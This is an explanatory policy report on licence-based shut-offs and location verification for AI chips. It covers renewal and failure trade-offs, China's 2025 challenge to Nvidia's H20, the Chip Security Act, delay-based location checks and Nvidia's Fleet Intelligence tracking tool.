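Renewing more often is a better way to protect honest owners than lengthening the licence. An owner who renewed a 14-day licence every day would survive an outage of almost 13 days instead of seven. A thief could still get at most 14 days of use, although the average would rise from 10.5 days to 13.5. Daily renewal is easy for a data centre with an internet connection but a nuisance where somebody has to carry the files in. It would also soon use up the fuses that record licences in Petrie's firmware design.

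The chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal to renew its licence, so any schedule gives a thief as much time as it gives an honest owner during an outage. If the chip keeps running for 13 days without contact from the issuer, it does so in both cases.

### One failed renewal, or all of them

Renewals can also fail one at a time, which matters most in large training runs. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, that each renews its licence once a day, and that one renewal in a million fails and stops the chip. The expected number of failures is

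100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 per day,

or one every ten days. In a synchronised training run, one stopped chip can halt the other 99,999. A run of 30 days would have about three such interruptions.

Each one might waste an hour, including the work lost since the last saved copy and the time to swap in a spare chip. That is 100,000 of the 24 million chip-hours in ten days, or about 0.4%, which an operator would find annoying but could tolerate.

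The operator could also avoid nearly all of these interruptions by renewing early enough to try again. If the second attempt also had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, independent of the first, both attempts would fail for some chip in the data centre about once in 27,000 years. In practice, double failures would be more common because the same broken cable or faulty chip might spoil both attempts, but with a day or two to notice the problem, the operator could still prevent most stoppages.

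Retrying does not help when the issuer itself has failed, because every attempt fails for the same reason. Once the licences ran out, all 100,000 chips would stop. Each further day would lose 2.4 million chip-hours, equal to 24 of the single failures, or about eight months' worth of them. Spare chips would not help either, nor would a second data centre in another country using the same issuer. A very low failure rate in daily operation is therefore weak evidence that a licence scheme is dependable.

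### Safeguards that also help smugglers

Most safeguards for honest owners work by keeping a chip running when its permission is in doubt, and that usually gives the holder of a diverted chip something too:

| Safeguard | What an honest owner gains | What it costs enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7-day grace period | 7 more days to restore renewals | 7 more days of use for a thief |
| One 14-day reserve licence | 14 more days | 14 more days, if the thief gets the reserve as well |
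| Two issuers, either of which can renew | Renewals continue if one issuer fails | A smuggler needs to deceive or bribe only one of them |
| 30 days' notice before a refusal, with a right of appeal | Time to correct a mistake | 30 more days of use, and a warning to hide the chips |
| Compensation for wrongful shut-off | Some of the losses back | An issuer that may hesitate to refuse anyone |

A seven-day grace period gives a thief as much extra time as a licence that lasts seven days longer, but it also gives the owner a warning. Nvidia's virtual GPUs already have a grace period when they lose contact with the licence server. The period would have to be long enough to find and repair an unfamiliar fault, which took O2 and Ericsson about 12 hours. Slowing the chip afterwards, instead of stopping it, would help only a little.

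Reserve licences would do less damage if they were kept away from the chips. A law firm or a regulator in the owner's country could hold them and release them only if the issuer announced an outage. A thief who emptied the data centre would then get no licences. But the holder would be another party to trust, and could give the reserves to a smuggler.

Having two issuers helps only if they do not share a weakness. O2 and SoftBank were separate companies on different continents, but an expired certificate in the same supplier's software disrupted both on the same day. Using two issuers also gives up the protection against forgery that quorum signing offers.

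Some useful safeguards weaken enforcement very little. The manufacturer could publish every condition that makes the chip stop and let independent experts check the firmware against the list. The chip could also keep a signed record, readable by the owner, of its firmware versions and the reason for each stop. In a dispute like Newag's, this record could help show whether the software had changed after the sale. A smuggler who read it would learn only why the chip had stopped.

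*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* specifies licences that last for days, backup copies of the issuer's keys in different places, and emergency routes for the messages, such as a satellite link. One of its security goals is that nobody can exploit the blocks to stop legitimate use. But it has no provisions for notice, appeal or compensation.

### When the issuer is wrong

Those missing provisions would matter even with an honest issuer and perfect hardware, because evidence of diversion is often doubtful. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of a million chips have been diverted, and that the issuer's checks flag 90% of these but also wrongly flag 1% of the rest. The issuer would flag 9,000 diverted chips and 9,900 legitimate ones. If it refused to renew the licences of all flagged chips, more than half of its refusals would be wrong. This problem is typical of any search for something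 rare.

Most of these owners could prove their case on appeal, for instance by showing an inspector the chips at their declared address. But if the chips stop during the appeal, an owner who wins after a month has still lost a month's work. Letting the chips run until the appeal is decided would avoid this, but smugglers would then appeal too, to gain time.

The issuer could reduce the second problem by granting one-day licences during an appeal and ending them if the owner did not admit an inspector within, say, a week. A smuggler who could not produce the chips would gain about eight days. However, some honest owners, such as military contractors or companies with secret research, might refuse to admit a foreign inspector. One-day licences would also expose every honest owner who appealed to brief outages at the issuer.

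Users received modest compensation for the two certificate failures, with Rift owners getting $15 of credit and O2 customers getting goodwill credits. O2 itself planned to claim tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson. To recover their losses, users of licensed chips would probably need a contract or a law that named who had to pay. If 10,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour stopped for a week, the lost rent alone would be about $3.4 million. A government that issued the licences might be immune from a claim for that loss.

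Liability rules would also influence the issuer's decisions. An issuer that had to pay for every wrongful refusal, but nothing for renewing a smuggler's licence, would tend to renew in doubtful cases. With no liability, it would have little reason to check its evidence before stopping someone's chips. A fund could pay owners quickly without anyone proving negligence, and the issuer could contribute a smaller amount for each mistake. That would preserve some incentive to be careful without making every refusal a financial risk.

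## China's challenge to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely. The H20 was a slowed-down version of the H100, designed for China to comply with American export rules. It had no known licence check, and nobody appears to have published evidence of a hidden shut-off in it. Even so, the dispute is the best available evidence of how a large importing country reacts to the idea that foreigners might be able to disable its chips.

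### From an American ban to a Chinese summons

The US government stopped shipments of the H20 to China in mid-April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China*. On 9 May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. In July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had "assured" it of the necessary export licences. Asia Times cites a Reuters report that Nvidia then ordered 300,000 H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

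On 21 July the Ministry of State Security had already warned on WeChat that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, meaning hidden ways to get into a device or control it. It recommended Chinese chips for sensitive positions. In the same week, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location checks on advanced AI chips.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave two reasons for the summons in its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shut-off were "already mature". The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave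 nobody remote access or control.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines that might have followed were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), trivial beside a $3.6 billion order. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC began a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The CAC had not opened such a review of Nvidia when it summoned the company.

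### The evidence for a hidden shut-off

Some English reports made the allegation sound more definite than it was. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report saying the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. In Geopolitechs' translation, the CAC wrote only that the technologies were mature, which does not mean that the H20 contains them.

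The CAC did not name its experts. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, mentions Bill Foster, an American congressman and former physicist. Foster had said that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. This is plausible, since every H100 has its own private key and can sign reports about itself. But Foster was talking about tracking, and the report names nobody who had found a remote shut-off.

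CGTN also mentions Cotton's bill. If anything, the bill is evidence against the H20 having location checks, because Cotton would have had less reason to propose making them mandatory if the chips already performed them.

The most detailed technical claims came on 9 or 10 August (sources differ) from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Schneider and Zhang summarise them in *H20 Hate From Official China*. In hardware, someone could set the chip to shut down under certain physical conditions, or alter the bootloader, the code that starts the firmware. In software, updates to CUDA could contain secret vulnerabilities. All of these are possible, but the manufacturer of almost any complex chip could do the same, including a Chinese manufacturer.

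Chinese columnist Wang Xinxi speculated that Nvidia "may have already added" tracking even though Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, according to Asia Times. He argued that a backdoor was technically possible because Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data. Another commentator, citing the chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, claimed that someone could implant malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested.

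Neither the CAC nor the state media appear to have published evidence of a shutdown mechanism in the H20, such as a condition in the firmware that stops the chip or a recording of an outside command that does so. By comparison, the researchers who examined Newag's trains in Poland described specific conditions in the software that made a train lock up.

Nvidia's denial is also hard to check because the company leaves much of its chips' security undocumented, as Gu and colleagues found with the H100. The CAC was asking Nvidia to prove a negative. The company could have shown the H20's firmware to independent examiners, but even a clean result would have covered only the version they saw.

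On 13 August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly used tracking devices to catch people diverting high-end chips to China. Schneider and Zhang took this as a sign that the Chinese security services had been "onto something". The report did make the services' suspicion of American tracking look more reasonable. But investigators added these trackers to particular goods. They were not a function that Nvidia designed into the H20, and they could not shut down a chip.

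American policy proposals were therefore central to the Chinese case. The CAC cited them in its notice, CGTN and the columnists cited them too, and Geopolitechs considers the location-check plans the CAC's key reason for acting. No law required any control on a chip at that point, but lawmakers' discussion of one was enough for Chinese officials to cite.

### Nvidia's argument against built-in controls

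Nvidia gave its fullest answer on 5 August, in a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber pointed out that Nvidia makes chips for medical scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic management and self-driving cars, as well as for AI data centres. He wrote that the chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because a control built into every chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system. A kill switch would be a single flaw that could do so, and the owner could not remove it.

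Reber also cited Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that could let a program read data it wasn't authorized to access. When researchers found them, governments and companies hurried to remove the danger. He thought it perverse for a government to order companies to add a vulnerability instead.

Accidents support this argument better than hacking does. The O2 outage happened without an attacker, and a licence issuer could fail in the same way. A hacker who stole the issuer's signing key could not use it to stop honest owners' chips, because those chips would still receive genuine licences. To stop the chips, the hacker would have to disable the issuer for longer than the licences lasted, tamper with its list of approved chips, or obtain the key that signs the firmware.

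Nvidia's firmware key is already a single point of failure, and adding a licence would create a second. Reber's list of uses also overstates how widely the danger would extend under most proposals, which cover data centre AI chips but not game consoles or most scanners. A hospital that sent its scans to an AI model in a data centre could still be affected.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, promoted from 1993. It was supposed to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen when it had legal authority. Lecture slides from UC San Diego explain the general method, key escrow, in its simplest form. Alice encrypts a message m with a secret key k and sends three things:

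- m, encrypted with k;
- k, encrypted so that only Bob can recover it;
- k again, encrypted so that only law enforcement can recover it.

Bob uses the second item to read the message. An officer with a search warrant can use the third.

Reber wrote that researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper, that it created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. CSIS makes the same comparison and adds that European and Asian firms appealed to privacy and sovereignty to market alternatives, and that American companies lost business, though it gives no figures.

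The comparison with Clipper is imperfect because stolen keys would give a thief different powers in the two systems. Clipper's escrowed keys would have let a thief listen to private calls, including any recorded earlier, whereas the key that signs a licence does not reveal the owner's data. The best-known flaw in Clipper, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while preventing the government from recovering their key. That is more like a smuggler bypassing a licence check than a hacker attacking an honest owner.

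| | Clipper chip | Signed firmware today | Renewable licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the key holder can do | Listen to calls | Offer new firmware | Decide whether a chip keeps running |
| How the owner can avoid it | Use other encryption | Not install the update | No lawful way, once the chip needs a licence |
| What happens if the key holder disappears | Calls still work | The chip keeps its old firmware | The chip stops when its licence runs out |

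The Clipper chip is a better precedent for the loss of trust. Foreign buyers knew that the American government would hold the keys, and they could buy something else, so they did not need proof that it would misuse them. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, so a similar loss of trust might take longer to affect sales.

### Owner control and remote control

Reber accepted that phones have features such as remote wipe, but argued that these are optional software that the user controls. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

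The distinction is sound, and it also explains why optional software can't enforce export rules. A cloud company could use its own lock to disable its chips if they were stolen, but it would remove the lock before selling them to a forbidden buyer. Export enforcement works only if someone other than the willing seller and buyer controls the chip, and Reber objects to that outside control.

Not all of Nvidia's products fit his principle. The virtual GPU licences are optional, but owners could not switch off the 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining. Nobody could trigger that limit remotely, so it wasn't a kill switch, but Nvidia was still willing to sell hardware with a restriction that many owners did not want.

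The parking brake analogy also fits an "off" command better than a licence. Under a licence scheme, the car would need a new code from the dealer every month. This would be harder for a stranger to abuse, because there would be no remote control to steal, but every car would stop if the dealer went out of business.

### A disclosed licence and the power to sign firmware

Reber condemned "secret" backdoors and controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". Supporters of licensing can reply that they propose neither. A licence scheme could publish its terms, including who may refuse a renewal and why, and the buyer could read them before paying. The supporters are right that "backdoor" is the wrong word for a publicly known condition of sale.

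Disclosure doesn't answer the rest of his objection. The driver in his example could know all about the dealer's remote control and still depend on the dealer's goodwill to brake. Consent also means less if every advanced chip comes with a licence, since buyers must accept it or go without. A published list of conditions is reassuring only if outsiders can confirm that the firmware contains no others.

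Another reply is that Nvidia already has comparable power, because its chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The company could write an update that stopped a chip on a certain date, and an owner who could not read the firmware might install it without noticing the cutoff. A Chinese buyer who distrusts Nvidia, or thinks the American government could compel it to act, is therefore little safer with a chip that has no licence check. Yuyuan Tantian's worries about the bootloader and CUDA updates would apply equally to a chip without licensing.

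But "comparable" overstates the similarity, because an H20's owner can keep the old firmware, disconnect the chip from the internet and run it for years, even if Nvidia goes bankrupt or the American government forbids all contact. With a renewable licence, the owner would have to keep asking the issuer for renewals. Nvidia would have to act to stop an H20 that is already in use, and might get caught, whereas an issuer could stop a licensed chip by not renewing its licence. China would therefore give up real independence by accepting licensed chips, even if the issuer described the terms honestly.

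The US government could already restrict China's supply of chips, as it did by stopping H20 shipments in April 2025. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the Chinese government as wary of American control over its supply of advanced chips. An export ban stops future shipments but leaves the chips already in China running, while renewable licences would extend American control to those chips.

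### Why Nvidia's sales in China fell

Pressure on buyers grew in August. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary headed "How can we trust you, Nvidia?", according to Tech Edition's *Nvidia’s H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. That emphasis is consistent with a real security concern, though state buyers are also the easiest for officials to direct.

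China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year before the dispute. By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, and the company expected no change in the following quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. The fall was clearly very large, but these figures don't give its exact size because the first covers all of Nvidia's business in China and the second covers only data centres.

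The security allegation was only one of several causes. The American ban came more than three months before the summons, and Nvidia had already taken its $5.5 billion write-off before the CAC first objected. When sales resumed, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the chips, which further concerned Beijing. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 also rose after two American cabinet members said publicly that the chip was not advanced and that one benefit of selling it was to slow Huawei's growth.

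Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Yuyuan Tantian's article also criticised the H20's performance. It called the chip inadequate for training models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and said its energy efficiency was 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for other advanced chips. Tech Edition quotes the Chinese research firm ICwise as saying, in a note that later disappeared, that the CAC's action also reminded companies not to depend too heavily on one chip.

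Schneider and Zhang think different parts of the Chinese government had different aims. The security services distrust foreign technology in general. Industrial officials could use the scare to increase demand for Huawei's chips or push Nvidia to lower its prices. Diplomats could present the return of the H20 as no great favour, so that China would not owe the United States a concession in trade talks. These motives are inferred, but they explain why the complaints ranged so widely.

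Chinese companies had reasons both to buy H20s and to avoid them. Tencent, one of the country's largest internet companies, announced in August 2025 that it had enough chips and did not plan to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). It planned to rely on Chinese chips and more efficient software. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. One data centre operator told the *Financial Times* that buying H20s had become "politically incorrect", which suggests he worried more about officials than about a hidden shut-off.

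By February 2026 US policy had changed again, and the government was prepared to let Chinese firms buy the H200, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's Chinese data centre revenue was still near zero that August. An American ban alone therefore cannot explain the lost sales, although the conditions on new exports may have contributed. Nothing published so far shows how much of the loss came from fear of a remote shut-off.

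Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips after the sales stopped. In November 2026 Chinese AI companies were rushing to rent Nvidia hardware outside China before Congress could restrict it, according to The Straits Times. Many of them had also bought smuggled chips. They would presumably have been more reluctant if they had thought Nvidia could read their data or stop their work at will. The Chinese government's suspicion could still be sincere, because it has other worries, such as a shut-off during a war.

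### Buyers in other countries

Much less evidence comes from countries outside the dispute. CSIS predicts that governments in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will look for other suppliers if American chips come with built-in enforcement. It says chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit by appearing more neutral, even if their products were no better.

Its main example is the American F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or withdrawn from plans to buy it, partly because they worried about American control through its software, and also because of cost and a wish for strategic autonomy. The case shows that friendly governments take this kind of dependence seriously when they buy weapons. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, because governments can choose between several fighter jets more easily than they can replace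 Nvidia, and a stopped data centre is usually less dangerous than a grounded air force.

*NVIDIAs H20 Chips and China* (2025), by the Indian think tank CLAWS, treats the dispute and the proposed American rules as a question of trust in global supply chains. A think tank's paper does not show what the Indian government would buy. No government outside China is publicly known to have rejected an AI chip because a foreign issuer could stop it from working, but no such chip is on sale.

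Asia Times points out that the United States acted on a similar fear in 2019, when it banned Huawei routers over concerns about backdoors. American officials could hardly expect other governments to wait for proof of a hidden control before refusing a foreign product. With a renewable licence, those governments would not need proof, because the control would be known to exist.

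## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

The American proposals that China's internet regulator cited against Nvidia in 2025 have since shifted from disabling chips to locating them. The Chip Security Act would make exporters show that their AI chips had not gone to forbidden countries, and in early December 2026 Congress looked likely to pass it. Nvidia has begun to require some foreign customers to install its own tracking software. The bill does not provide for disabling a chip found in the wrong place, and as far as is publicly known, Nvidia's software would not disable one either.

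### From Foster's plan to the present bill

In spring 2025 Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would track AI chips after their sale and stop them from starting up in places their export terms forbade. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* said the aim was to let chips be "bricked", or made useless, if they went to China. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that the bill would give the Commerce Department six months to write the rules, and that Google was already tracking its own AI chips across its data centres for security.

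The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored that May with the Republican Bill Huizenga, kept the tracking but dropped the shut-off. The original text from the U.S. Congress gave Commerce 180 days to require that exported chips be "outfitted with" location verification. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft from July, allowed a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which fits a check outside the chip as well as one inside it.

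By June 2026 locating the chip had become optional. The version that Huizenga offered as an addition to the House defence bill, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), calls only for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a forbidden country. An exporter could use any of these, if Commerce accepted it:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved address;
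- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks in which a chip answers a signal, or "ping", from a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence where the chips have not gone.

The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are promises made by people, not signed reports that a chip makes about itself. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might demand pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept a yearly statement from a large American one in Ireland.

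The requirement applies only to chips exported for use in data centres. A chip sold inside the United States would not need any mechanism, so a smuggler could buy one there and take it abroad without having to defeat a location check.

### What Commerce would have to do, and when

Huizenga's text gives Commerce these deadlines:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce does |
|---|---|
| At once | Starts to assess possible mechanisms and their costs |
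| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | Issues the final rules and requires a mechanism on exports |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Reports on possible improvements |
| Up to 2 years after each assessment of improvements | May require the improved mechanisms |

If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, exporters would need a mechanism by the end of 2027. That first mechanism would have to use techniques already feasible when the bill becomes law, which would rule out FlexHEG's enclosures and Petrie's embedded blocks. Improvements from the first assessment could arrive as late as the end of 2030.

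The later studies come closer to licensing. Commerce would have to examine ways of preventing tampering, and could examine any other method it thought appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips. For each method, it would estimate the effect on performance, the risk of new security flaws, and what it would cost an attacker to defeat the method on a large scale. The cost estimate would be useful well beyond this bill, because Petrie and Aarne had no such figure for their enclosure.

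Commerce would also recommend whether to relax export controls for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. CNAS proposed a similar incentive in 2024, but it wanted binding promises to manufacturers rather than just recommendations.

### Whether the bill allows a shut-off

Under one clause, nothing in the bill may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means limiting a device to a particular area. The wording is broad enough to cover throttling, because slowing a chip reduces what it can do.

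The clause limits what the bill obliges Commerce to do, but it does not forbid Commerce to require a shut-off or a manufacturer to add one. It also preserves any powers Commerce already has under other export laws. Officials might therefore try to use those powers to make a licence check a condition of some exports. They might also try to require one later as an "enhanced" mechanism, which the bill allows but does not mandate. Nvidia would probably argue in court that Congress had shown it did not want this, and the text does not rule out that argument.

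The bill also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical hardware changes. Checks that manufacturers can add through software or firmware remain an option.

For now, Congress is asking for much less than Foster first proposed, but he still wants a way to shut chips off. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster has not yet published the text, but if chips had to repeat the check often enough, this could be the first American bill to require something like the licence cycle.

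### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version of the bill would include the act. By November the Senate's version did include it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

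Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, when he agreed to include the bill in the version that the two chambers had negotiated. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks who said the bill had changed very little. Congress had yet to publish the final text or vote on it, so the wording on kill switches could differ from Huizenga's June version.

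The Chip Security Act is likely to become law because it is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. But measures can be dropped before the bill passes. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got another chip bill removed from that year's package.

### Measuring distance by delay

The ping in Huizenga's list relies on no signal travelling faster than light. A "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, as saying that modern AI chips can already prove their identity this way.

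Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has had time to travel at most 300t km in total, and half of that was the return journey. The distance d to the chip therefore satisfies

d ≤ 300t / 2 = 150t km.

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which gives roughly 100t km. This figure is more realistic for ordinary internet traffic, but a smuggler could exceed it by using a radio link, so only the first figure is a firm limit.

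Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore, and its reply takes 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,200 km of the server, or about 800 km if the signal went through fibre. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The 8-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the whole of mainland China, though it doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur.

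A slow reply is much less informative. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, perhaps in Shenzhen, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Signing the answer also takes time, and five milliseconds of it would add 750 km to the firm limit. Servers in several cities would narrow the area, but only if some of the replies were fast.

A smuggler could no longer pass the check by relaying the request through an office in Singapore, because the detour to China would delay the reply. The more promising attack is to extract the chip's private key and install it in a computer near the landmark server. That computer could then answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away. Keeping the key secret therefore matters much more here than in a simple licence check.

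*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne, estimates that a delay-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Aarne also helped write the CNAS and FlexHEG proposals, but the estimate has some separate support. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest of the bill's options.

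Staff would cost more than the servers. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, which would cost about $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process applications and look for exporters without permits. The estimate does not show how much companies would pay. Exporters of these chips already need a government permit and have no right to one, so budget law does not count a new condition for getting it as a cost imposed on them.

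### Locking a chip to a region

A location check on its own only reports that a chip is missing. "Region locking" would also make a chip lose function if it failed the check. The simplest way to do this would be for the issuer to renew a chip's licence only if the chip replied to a ping quickly enough. The chip would stop or slow down when its licence ran out.

Region locking would remove one of the main weaknesses of a licence scheme, the time an issuer takes to learn of a diversion. The first attempt to renew from China would fail, so a thief could use a stolen chip with a 14-day licence for at most 14 days. Without region locking, the thief could use it for up to 74 days if the issuer took 60 days to learn of the theft. Shortening licences would also become more worthwhile, because slow detection would no longer account for most of the time a thief could use the chip.

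The cost would fall on honest owners with poor connections. Suppose that a server checks 100,000 chips once a day and that one check in 10,000 is too slow although the chip has not moved. That would produce

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 false alarms a day.

If failed checks only lead to reports, someone has to investigate ten cases a day, and Huizenga's text requires Commerce to allow a reasonable time for verification and repairs. If failed checks lead to shut-offs, ten chips stop every day, and each stop is enough to interrupt a large training run. Retrying the check would clear most of the alarms if the fault was brief.

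Region locking would also rule out renewal by memory stick alone, because a reply to a ping has to arrive within milliseconds. An isolated data centre would need its own landmark server or regular visits from inspectors, and the bill's list of acceptable mechanisms allows for inspections.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The company first presented it as a service for data centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of all their AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Blackwell chips were due to get it first. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology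 Review Reports* (2026).

In a May 2026 blog post, Nvidia said customers can use the tool to see all their chips around the world, monitor the machines' health, and check the chips' integrity cryptographically. The tool is free and open source, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Outsiders can therefore read the published code, but not the H100's firmware. None of the published accounts describes a way for the tool to disable a chip, and adding one would contradict Nvidia's 2025 statement against kill switches.

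On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence, until then a voluntary tool, a condition of business for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. The tool will verify which chips these companies have and where, so that Commerce can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

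The tool now monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips, which is a serious trial of the software but fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported. Anyone holding chips in China would have good reason not to install it, so those chips are the least likely to be running it.

Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could refuse to sell more chips to a provider that removed the software, which would hurt a growing company but not one that had already bought all the chips it wanted. It is also unclear how long a chip can stop reporting before Nvidia or the Commerce Department asks why. This matters because a smuggler will unplug the chip before moving it, leaving the missing reports as the tool's only evidence.

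### Huang before the Senate

Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He now told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He described "sources of leakages" in a vast and complicated supply chain but said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted the chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026).

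Huang also said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the rules but has little visibility into what happens to the chips after that. Location checks are meant to solve this problem. Huang's statement is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier assurances that no chips had been diverted, since the company could not see where they went.

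One detail of his testimony shows a limit of any location check. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed after the company refused to let it open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. A ping would not have helped, because a chip in a box has no power and cannot respond. A landmark server could not distinguish an honest company's spare chips in a warehouse from chips on a ship to Shenzhen, so somebody would still have to open the boxes.

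Huang cited Fleet Intelligence as a tool for detecting and preventing smuggling. Press accounts of the hearing mention no exchange about disabling chips. In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said before the hearing that every exported chip should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. Both wanted more information and tighter supervision, which the Chip Security Act would provide.

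### Industry objections and the sponsors' replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster recalled that in technical discussions, Nvidia's own representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm his account.

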